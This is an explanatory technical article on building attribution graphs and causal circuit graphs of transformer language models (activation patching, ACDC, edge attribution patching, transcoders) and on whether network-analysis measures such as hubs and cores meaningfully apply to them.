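# Attribution graphs and causal circuit graphs as inputs to network analysis

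## What are these graphs, and why would anyone look for hubs and cores in them?

A causal circuit graph shows which internal parts of a language model influence which others when the model produces an output. The parts are the nodes and the influences are the edges, usually with a number on each edge for its strength. These graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in network analysis, an older and separate discipline, look for nodes and groups of nodes that matter because of their position in a graph. The graph can represent anything, such as a power grid, a set of co-authors or a brain.

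Attribution graphs and causal circuit graphs consist of nodes and edges, so passing one to a network analysis tool takes a few lines of code. It is harder to tell whether the resulting hubs and cores correspond to anything in the model, and the answer depends on how the graph was built.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the token embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard layout, in which each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, followed by one MLP block ("multi-layer perceptron", a small, ordinary neural network). Attention heads move information from one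 token's position to another's, while the MLP block works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that appears very often in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

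The residual stream connects these components. It is a vector at each token position, equal to the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A component "reads" from the stream through a linear map and "writes" to it by adding its output. The stream itself does no processing. Because outputs are added together, an early head's contribution stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, and a component twenty layers later can read it directly. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the output weights of any layer by the input weights of any later layer gives "virtual weights" for that pair, however many layers lie between them.

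The same arrangement fixes the direction of every edge. A component can use only what earlier components have added, and attention in these models can read from earlier positions but not later ones. Edges therefore run forward through the layers. This makes the graph directed and acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

The graph is also nearly complete. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small make 10,296 pairs, and in 9,504 of them the heads are in different layers, so the earlier head can in principle feed the later one. Without weights, every head has exactly 132 connections, so none is a hub. Hubs can appear only after someone weights the edges or removes most of them.

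### Wiring, correlation and effect

Edge weights can be computed from the model's own parameters. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) take an earlier head A and a later head B, multiply the matrix for what A writes by the matrix for what B reads, and use the size of the product as the edge weight. For the route into B's queries, one of the three inputs to an attention head, the weight is ‖W_OV(A) · W_QK(B)‖, where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Similar terms cover the keys and values. No text passes through the model, so each model has one such graph. The graph records only the capacity for heads to communicate, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a large weight does not establish that the model uses the pathway on any particular input.

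A graph can also be built from correlations, by running text through the model, recording how active each unit is at each token, and linking the units whose activity rises and falls together. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this for the neurons within a layer, following the way brain researchers build networks from scanner data. Simple predictors given only the correlation graph explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variance in how well three small models predicted the text, compared with roughly 40 per cent for predictors given the activations themselves. The paper also reports "hub neurons" and a stable "default network".

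Correlation, however, has no direction and does not distinguish a direct connection from a shared cause. In a transformer there is always a shared cause, because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream. According to Li and colleagues, this inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude, so they first subtract the effect of the stream's overall size. Zheng and colleagues intervened on the top 1 per cent of neurons to check that these matter to performance, but this is evidence about the neurons, and the edges between them are still correlations.

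The wiring and the correlations also agree poorly. Li and colleagues found a correlation between the two sets of edge weights of −0.03 for GPT-2 Small and 0.00 for Pythia-160M, a model of the same shape with different training. Agreement was better within parts of the network, up to +0.40 in the earliest third of Pythia's layers. Still, finding a hub in one of these graphs gives a researcher little reason to expect the same hub in the other.

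Causal circuit graphs and attribution graphs instead record how much one part of a model contributed to another, or how much the output changes when a researcher interferes with the connection. They come in two families. The first is the component graph, whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers find the edges that matter through activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Those edges form a circuit, a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance on one task. The best-known example, which Wang and colleagues mapped in 2023, contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and accounts for how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

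An attribution graph is finer-grained. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, features and error nodes. Features are learned units, few of them active at a time, that often match a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "say a word starting with N". Error nodes hold whatever the features do not reproduce. An edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another as the model processes a single prompt.

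A drawback of measuring effect is that each graph describes a task or prompt rather than the model as a whole. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) gives circuits for three tasks in one model, Pythia-2.8B, with the same weights throughout. The circuit for factual recall had 234 nodes and 3,412 edges. The circuit for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, had 423 nodes and 7,834 edges. The circuit for HellaSwag, which tests whether it can choose a sensible ending to a passage, had 612 nodes and 14,234 edges.

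### What the measures count

Network analysts have many measures of a node's importance, and these can rank nodes differently even in a small graph. One example has five nodes, A to E, with the arrows A→B, A→C, B→C, C→D and D→E. The arrow D→E has a weight of 5, and every other arrow has a weight of 1.

The degree of a node is the number of its connections, and its strength is the sum of their weights. A path is a chain of edges from one node to another, and its length is the number of edges. Betweenness counts the pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through a given node (if several paths tie for shortest, each counts as an equal fraction). PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, scores each node by the share of time a walker would spend there if it mostly followed arrows at random and occasionally jumped to a random node. A node therefore scores well when other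 well-scoring nodes point to it.

| Node | Degree | Strength | Betweenness | PageRank | In the 2-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8% | yes |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12% | yes |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 22% | yes |
| D | 2 | 6 | 3 | 27% | no |
| E | 1 | 5 | 0 | 31% | no |

(The PageRank column assumes the usual 85 per cent chance of following an arrow, and a restart at random from E, which has no way out.)

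C ranks first on degree and betweenness, D on strength, and E on PageRank, even though E has only one connection. E scores high on PageRank because the arrows only point forward, so a random walker drifts towards the end of the graph. Measures of this type need some adapting before they suit a transformer. A hub is therefore a node that ranks high on a particular measure, and calling a node a hub means little without naming that measure.

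The remaining terms describe groups of nodes or the whole graph. Density is the number of edges divided by the number there could be. Five nodes in a forward-only order allow 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 edges, and the example has five, so its density is 0.5. A module is a group with many edges inside it and few leading out, such as A, B and C in the example. A k-core is the largest subgraph in which every node has at least k connections to other nodes of that subgraph. Repeatedly removing every node with fewer than two connections leaves the 2-core. In the example, E is removed first because it has only one connection. That leaves D with one connection, so D is removed next, and the triangle A, B, C remains.

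"Core" has the same problem as "hub". *Knotty-Centrality* (Shanahan and Wildie, 2012) describes a network of separate modules that each connect only to one central module. Every route between the outer modules crosses the centre, but no node there has an unusual number of connections, so a k-core search misses it. The paper proposes a measure that combines betweenness with the density of connections inside the group. In the 4,941-node power grid of the western United States, this measure picked out four nodes that together carried about 4.7 per cent of all the betweenness. Each had between 4 and 7 connections, while the best-connected node in the grid had 19.

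### The brain's connective core

The interest in cores comes largely from neuroscience. Brain researchers compile the known pathways between regions into a matrix, the connectome, and in several species they have found modules, short paths between any two regions, and a few heavily connected hubs. In *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, Shanahan (2012) drew on global workspace theory to propose a role for these hubs. The theory, from the psychologist Bernard Baars, holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Shanahan hypothesised that a connective core, a small set of central hubs with rich connections to one another, could carry such a workspace. The core would broadcast information to the rest of the brain and let any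 two processes influence each other without a dedicated link. Rival coalitions of processes would also compete there, with one winner at a time. Studies of human, macaque and cat brains had already reported such cores. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, his account of this work, Shanahan recalls that he expected to find one in birds too, and had to assemble a pigeon connectome from scattered studies to check. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* reported a core of five interconnected hubs. This fits the hypothesis, though a map of connections cannot show that the core integrates information.

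Shanahan's argument assumes that a network's wiring is good evidence of its traffic, which is true of brains but not of transformers. A brain region can directly influence only the regions it is directly connected to. Shanahan contrasts this with the internet, where messages can take many routes, so the cables reveal little about which computers are communicating. A transformer is closer to the internet because its residual stream gives almost every component a route to every later one. Its traffic therefore has to be measured separately, which is the main reason to prefer graphs of effect for this purpose.

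Some evidence now suggests that language models have a workspace too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal representations that a model is poised to put into words. They found that the model also uses these representations for flexible reasoning, and that they connect with its weights more broadly than other representations do, both upstream and downstream. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) liken this breadth to the long-range broadcasting they had proposed for the brain. They also list differences, two of which matter for graphs. First, the model's workspace is a set of directions in ordinary units that also carry other content, whereas their theory of the brain predicts dedicated cells. Second, the model lacks the recurrent loops that sustain activity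 in the brain's workspace. If they are right, a workspace could be entirely invisible in a graph whose nodes are whole attention heads, and would be more likely to show up in one whose nodes are features. Neither graph could contain a core that broadcasts back to the nodes that fed it, at least within a single pass through the layers.

### One graph or thousands

Most of the measures above assume a single graph that doesn't change. A connectome roughly fits this assumption, but brain activity fits it less well. *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks* compared people at rest with people doing two mental tasks and found that part of the core stayed the same while another part changed with the condition.

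Attribution graphs vary far more. Ameisen and colleagues trained sets of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and only about a hundred features are active at any one token position. A ten-token prompt therefore involves about a thousand features, and a prompt on another subject may involve mostly different ones. After pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, all specific to that prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, writing for researchers from five organisations who replicated the method, call such graphs "execution traces" as opposed to general algorithms. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. By the time they wrote, users of Neuronpedia, a public website for this kind of research, had generated more than 7,000 of these graphs, and merging graphs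 from several prompts was still a suggestion for future work.

So there is no single matrix to analyze. The analyst first has to decide whether a hub is a node that ranks high on one prompt, on most prompts, or in some combined graph, and these can easily be different nodes.

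## How does patching produce a graph of a model's components?

Researchers build each component graph from many prompts that share a task, which partly avoids the problem of having a separate graph for every prompt. They start with every possible connection in the model and keep the edges that matter to the task. The methods for choosing those edges differ in how much computation they need and how reliable they are, and all of them affect the degrees, weights and paths that a network analyst measures.

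Even the starting graph depends on how edges are defined. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 11,467 in Pythia-160M, which has the same shape. Nearly all of the difference arises because the larger count has separate edges into each head's queries, keys and values, while the smaller has one edge per pair of components. With separate edges, an attention head receives three edges from each earlier component and an MLP block receives one, so heads have a higher in-degree before anyone runs a prompt.

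### Activation patching

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts and a metric. In the name task, where the model completes the sentence about Mary and John, the clean prompt is the ordinary sentence. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so that nothing in the sentence favours "Mary" over "John". The usual metric is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Hanna and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small's logit difference averages 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones.

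The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, storing the internal activations from both runs. A third run uses the clean prompt again but replaces one activation with its stored value from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls from 3.80 to 2.80, that activation was responsible for one point of the difference. This procedure is called noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary. To test whether the component is sufficient, the researcher uses denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run.

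Patching an edge is only slightly harder than patching a node. Since a component v reads a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can replace the contribution of one component, u, in that sum while every other component still receives u's clean output. Repeating this for many edges at once also gives a test of a finished circuit. Every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value, and the circuit's faithfulness is

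(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the metric for the circuit, b is the metric for the full model on clean prompts, and b′ is the metric for the full model on corrupted prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.0 on the task above would have a faithfulness of (3.0 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.79.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. Both prompts in the example call for a name at the end, so a component that only detects that a name should come next will behave identically in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, so it gets no edges, even if it is essential to the model. The graph therefore contains the components that behave differently on the two prompts, and a search for hubs could miss a general-purpose one.

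### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Researchers first found circuits by patching components by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It compares predictions using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The algorithm works as follows:

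1. Start with the full graph, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, go through the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Remove the edge temporarily by giving it its corrupted value. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values too.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph, averaged over the prompts.
5. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than a threshold, τ, delete it for good. Otherwise put it back.

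Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 Small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The size of the graph depends on τ, and the amount of computation depends on the number of edges, since each test needs another pass through the model. Makou and colleagues spent about 736 GPU-hours extracting 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

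Because ACDC deletes edges as it goes, each test depends on the earlier deletions. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC deletes the first because removing it changes nothing, then keeps the second because it is now the only source of that information. A network analyst would then count a connection for one component and none for the other, although the model uses them in the same way. Conmy and colleagues noticed that the order of the edges affected their results in one experiment. An absent edge in an ACDC graph is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the connection.

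ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. The hand-made circuit for the name task includes "negative" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. Conmy and colleagues could not recover these heads using the logit difference as the metric, and using the KL divergence they recovered them only at very small values of τ.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

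Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate test of each edge with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from u to v the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient ∇ᵥL is how fast the metric L changes as the input of v changes. For example, if u's output is a single number that rises by 3 when the prompt is corrupted, and each extra unit reaching v lowers L by 0.4, the edge's score is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. The score is a first-order approximation because it applies the rate measured on the clean prompt to the whole change in u's output.

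The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. The forward passes give the clean and corrupted outputs of every component. The backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient at every component's input. Scoring an edge then takes one multiplication of two stored vectors. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges, and keep the top k.

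In this formula, for a given pair of prompts, all the edges leaving u share the factor (z′ᵤ − zᵤ), and all the edges entering v share the factor ∇ᵥL. A head whose output changes a lot between the two prompts therefore tends to have larger scores on all its outgoing edges. Partly for this reason, the top k edges will tend to cluster on a few nodes, and a hub in an EAP graph may reflect one large activation change rather than many separate lines of communication.

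The estimates can also be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with true patching effects in a small model that fills in argument names in Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large. Even so, EAP matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, then ACDC on the remaining edges.

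EAP fails completely when the gradient is zero, because every edge then scores zero. This always happens if the metric is the KL divergence from the full model's own predictions. That divergence is never negative and is exactly zero on the unpatched clean run, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. A milder form of the problem occurs when the metric is flat near the clean prompt but changes further away.

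Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to an output. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradient over the blends:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

In the last part of the formula, z and z′ without subscripts are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts. With m = 1, the method is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which makes it about five times slower than EAP but still fast. Most of the blends differ from the clean prompt, so the KL divergence has a usable gradient at those points.

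### When the top edges do not connect

The edges with the highest scores need not form a path from the input to the output. Hanna and colleagues found an example in subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 Small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. They selected edges by score, then repeatedly removed nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges until no such nodes remained. This removed every edge from the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges, and left only 807 edges in the 1,000-edge circuit. Much of this loss occurred because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block.

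To reduce this problem, Hanna and colleagues select edges with a greedy search instead of a simple ranking. The search starts at the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the highest absolute score that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a path to the output but may still lack one from the input, which is why the agreement circuits collapsed under this procedure too.

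How connected the graph is therefore depends partly on the selection rule. A greedy search builds a graph in which every node can reach the output, so this property is not a discovery about the model. If a plain top-k cut was used instead, the graph may be in fragments, and betweenness and path length will be misleading because some of the model's routes are missing a link. Analysts therefore need to know whether the graph was published before or after dead ends were removed.

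### Learned edge masks

Both EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if all the others stayed in place. In the example of two interchangeable edges, patching either one alone has almost no effect, so even perfect scores could leave both out of the circuit. Learned masks avoid this by considering the edges together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the model's output close to the original while moving the graph towards a target sparsity. After training, the method keeps or drops each edge by comparing its number with a cut-off such as 0.5.

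Some methods combine the two approaches. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP scores to narrow the graph and then trains a mask on what remains. The first step must not remove too much, because some heads in the name task have weak individual scores but matter in combination with others.

### Which method gives the best circuits?

Mueller and colleagues compared many of these methods on four tasks and four language models. Their main error measure, the integrated circuit–model distance, uses circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of a model's edges to all of them. It plots faithfulness against size and takes the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is the best score. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Small and for Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters:

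| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs narrowly did best on average across the benchmark's eleven combinations of task and model, with a mean error of about 0.068, compared with 0.075 for plain EAP. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen-2.5, given that EAP is only an approximation of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is so slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time do not reliably predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP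 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a later competition based on the benchmark.

Makou and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about EAP-IG. Their main task was copying, in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. They compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which Mueller and colleagues did not include, and gave both methods the same number of edges. In four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover about half of the full model's accuracy. Makou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to top-k selection, which can keep edges that do not connect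 into a working circuit.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies measured success. The benchmark's error measure gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with less than a tenth of the model's edges contribute only a tenth of the score. Makou and colleagues' ACDC circuits for these four models had between 2.8 and 12.3 per cent of the edges. EAP-IG could fail badly at such sizes and still do well on the benchmark. The benchmark also measures only how strongly a circuit favours the right answer over one alternative, while Makou and colleagues required the right answer to beat every other token in the vocabulary.

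Network analysts usually want sparse graphs, so the comparison at small sizes is more relevant to them, and it favours ACDC. However, that comparison covers only one task and one family of models, so it is safest to measure the faithfulness of the specific graph being studied, at the size used in the analysis.

### Testing the edges or only the nodes

A high faithfulness score does not always support the specific edges in a graph. Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways of running a circuit. Edge-level evaluation gives clean activations only to the edges the algorithm selected. Source-level evaluation gives them to every edge that leaves a component with at least one selected outgoing edge. If a circuit contains the edge A→C but not A→B or A→D, source-level evaluation gives all three clean activations.

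To measure how much this matters, Makou and colleagues tested only the edges that appeared in their circuits for all five sets of prompts, which differed in how common the words were. Depending on the model, these shared edges had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 under edge-level evaluation and 0.51 to 0.99 under source-level evaluation. Source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The shared edges are a deliberately incomplete set, and the gap would have to be smaller for a full circuit with high edge-level accuracy. Still, the results show that an inadequate set of edges can look almost perfect under source-level evaluation, the more lenient test, which Makou and colleagues say most circuit studies use.

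Source-level evaluation can reasonably test a list of important components, but it offers little support for claims about degree or betweenness, because the graph the researchers ran has many more edges than the one they drew. In the larger graph, each selected component sends its output to every later component, so its out-degree depends only on its layer. Calling a head a hub because of its selected edges requires support from an edge-level evaluation.

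### Signs, weights and pooling

EAP scores can be positive or negative, since some edges help the model give the right answer and others hinder it. Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score to keep both kinds in the circuit. Selecting only the highest positive scores would give better performance but a less complete picture of the model. The signs are still worth keeping after selection. By the chain rule, the signed scores on all the edges leaving a component in the full graph add up to the EAP estimate for patching that whole component, whereas absolute scores do not. A head with two outgoing edges of +3 and −3 has a strength of 6 if the signs are dropped, but its estimated net effect is zero, so it could rank as a hub even though patching it would barely change the metric.

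ACDC and learned masks end by keeping or dropping each edge without giving it a weight, which is enough to compute degree or a k-core but not strength. The rise in divergence that ACDC measures for each edge could serve as a weight, but it depends on which edges the algorithm had already deleted. EAP and EAP-IG give every edge a score in the units of the metric. Hanna and colleagues encourage researchers to publish these scores with their circuits so that comparisons can account for each edge's importance. EAP scores track true effects only loosely, so an analyst who relies on strength would do well to check the highest-scoring edges by patching them directly.

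A component graph also averages effects over many prompts, which can hide an edge that matters on only a few of them. Suppose that removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.005 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the others. The average rise is 0.0005, which is below the τ of about 0.0006 that Makou and colleagues used for Pythia-160M, so ACDC would delete the edge. When scores are signed, an edge that helps on half the prompts and hinders on the other half can also average to zero. Averaging absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues do, prevents this but discards the direction of the effect.

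Researchers usually combine token positions as well. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, a single decision about each edge applies at all 21 positions in the prompt. A head may carry one kind of information at an early token and another at the last, and the graph will assign both sets of connections to the same node. The node could then have a high degree because it combines connections from several unrelated functions. Researchers can instead give each component a separate node at each position, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small and a 21-token prompt, this turns 156 heads and MLP blocks into 3,276 nodes, and the nodes correspond from one prompt to the next only if all the prompts have the same layout.

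## How does a replacement model produce a graph for one prompt?

Component graphs treat each MLP block as a single node, even though one block does many unrelated jobs. An attribution graph divides the blocks into features and gives each feature its own node at every token position where it is active. Researchers build the graph by training a sparse substitute for the MLP blocks and rewriting the model so that almost every step is linear on a chosen prompt. They can then calculate how much each part contributes to every later part.

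### Transcoders

An MLP block's neurons make poor nodes because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and most neurons are active to some degree at every token. Researchers first dealt with this using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations at one point in a model as a sum of a few features. These features are easier to interpret than neurons, but the connections between them are still hard to interpret, because a feature before an MLP block affects one after it through all the neurons in between. Those neurons are nonlinear, so the effect may also change from one prompt to the next.

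Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by replacing the block itself. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using one wide layer of features:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the block at one token position, ŷ is the predicted output, and each entry of a is the activation of one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. For example, a feature with encoder vector (1, −0.5) and no bias has activation 3 when the input is (4, 2). If its decoder vector is (2, 0), it adds (6, 0) to the output.

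Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖a‖₁, the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the balance between sparsity and accuracy. A transcoder needs many features to be accurate when only a few are active. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used 163,840 per layer for the Qwen-3 models. Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

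A transcoder of this kind is "per-layer" because each feature writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to later layers as well:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σₖ W_dec(k→l) a(k), for k = 1 to l

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second equation reconstructs the MLP output at layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. In a 12-layer model, a feature in layer 3 therefore has ten decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 12. For the same number of features, cross-layer transcoders have more decoder parameters than per-layer transcoders by a factor of about half the number of layers, or roughly six in this example.

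### The local replacement model

A replacement model is the original model with transcoder outputs in place of all its MLP outputs. It can run on any text but often disagrees with the original. Ameisen and colleagues' best version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and matched the original's top prediction on about 50 per cent of test prompts, which were chosen so that the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59 per cent for GPT-2 Small. The models disagree partly because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors build up.

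The local replacement model avoids this problem by covering only one prompt. A researcher runs the original model on the prompt, stores its activations, and makes three changes:

1. Replace each MLP block with transcoder features, and add an error vector equal to the block's true output minus the reconstruction.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, so that each head combines information from earlier positions in the same proportions as in the original run.
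3. Freeze the normalisation denominators. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each component by dividing it by a measure of its size, and this number also stays at its stored value.

On this prompt, the rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original. The second and third changes also make the attention heads and the normalisation linear, since each now multiplies its input by fixed numbers. The only nonlinear step left is the one that turns each feature's total input into its activation.

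The exact match is no evidence that the features describe the model well. A transcoder that output only zeros would also match exactly, because the error vectors would then contain the entire output of every MLP block. A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the results. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The agreement got much worse over further layers.

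### Why the incoming edges add up

A feature's pre-activation is its total input before the ReLU or JumpReLU step. For a target feature t, it is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the residual stream at t's layer and position, plus a bias. The stream is itself a sum of token embeddings, decoder vectors multiplied by their features' activations, and error vectors. Some of these are already at t's position, and frozen attention heads bring others from earlier tokens. Since every route is linear, the dot product of the sum is the sum of the dot products:

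hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ + constant

In this equation, hₜ is the pre-activation of t, aₛ is the activation of a source feature s, and wₛₜ is the virtual weight, the amount by which hₜ rises for each extra unit of aₛ. The edge from s to t has the weight aₛwₛₜ, so the weights of t's incoming edges add up to hₜ, apart from a constant. Embeddings and error vectors have no separate activation, so their edge weights are the contributions of the whole vectors to hₜ. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to image generators, shows that the constant contains the biases and other terms that do not come from any node.

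The virtual weight is simplest when both features are at the same token and no attention head is involved. For per-layer transcoders, it is then the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, ignoring normalisation. With a decoder vector of (2, 1) and an encoder vector of (1, −0.5), the virtual weight is 1.5, and a source activation of 2 gives an edge weight of 3. Dunefsky and colleagues emphasise that the virtual weight is the same on every prompt and only the activation changes.

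Now suppose that the target is at a later token, and that the only route to it is a head that copies the vector unchanged but gives the source's position 40 per cent of its attention. The edge is then 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. This virtual weight does depend on the prompt, because the attention pattern does. In general, the virtual weight is a sum over every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads. For a cross-layer transcoder, it is also a sum over the source's decoder vectors for all the layers before the target:

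wₛₜ = Σₗ dₛ(l)ᵀ J(l→t) eₜ

Here dₛ(l) is the source's decoder vector for layer l, eₜ is the target's encoder vector, and J(l→t) is a matrix that combines all the routes between them. The software can compute all of a target's incoming edges without listing these routes individually. It runs a single backward pass from the target to get the sensitivity of the target's pre-activation to every earlier point in the model, then takes a dot product with each source's output vector. It repeats this for each target. Hanna and Ameisen stop at the 7,500 most influential features, and report that a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

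These weights are exact, unlike the estimates from edge attribution patching, but only for the local replacement model on that prompt. In the original model, removing a feature can also change attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed, or activate features that were inactive.

### Nodes and size

The finished graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
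|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Output | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

A feature active at five positions has five nodes, so a graph can have more feature nodes than distinct features. Hanna and Ameisen add output nodes in descending order of probability until the nodes cover 95 per cent of the total probability, up to a maximum of ten nodes. Not all published graphs have all four node types. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses embedding, feature and output nodes but no error nodes, so a feature's incoming edges no longer add up to its pre-activation.

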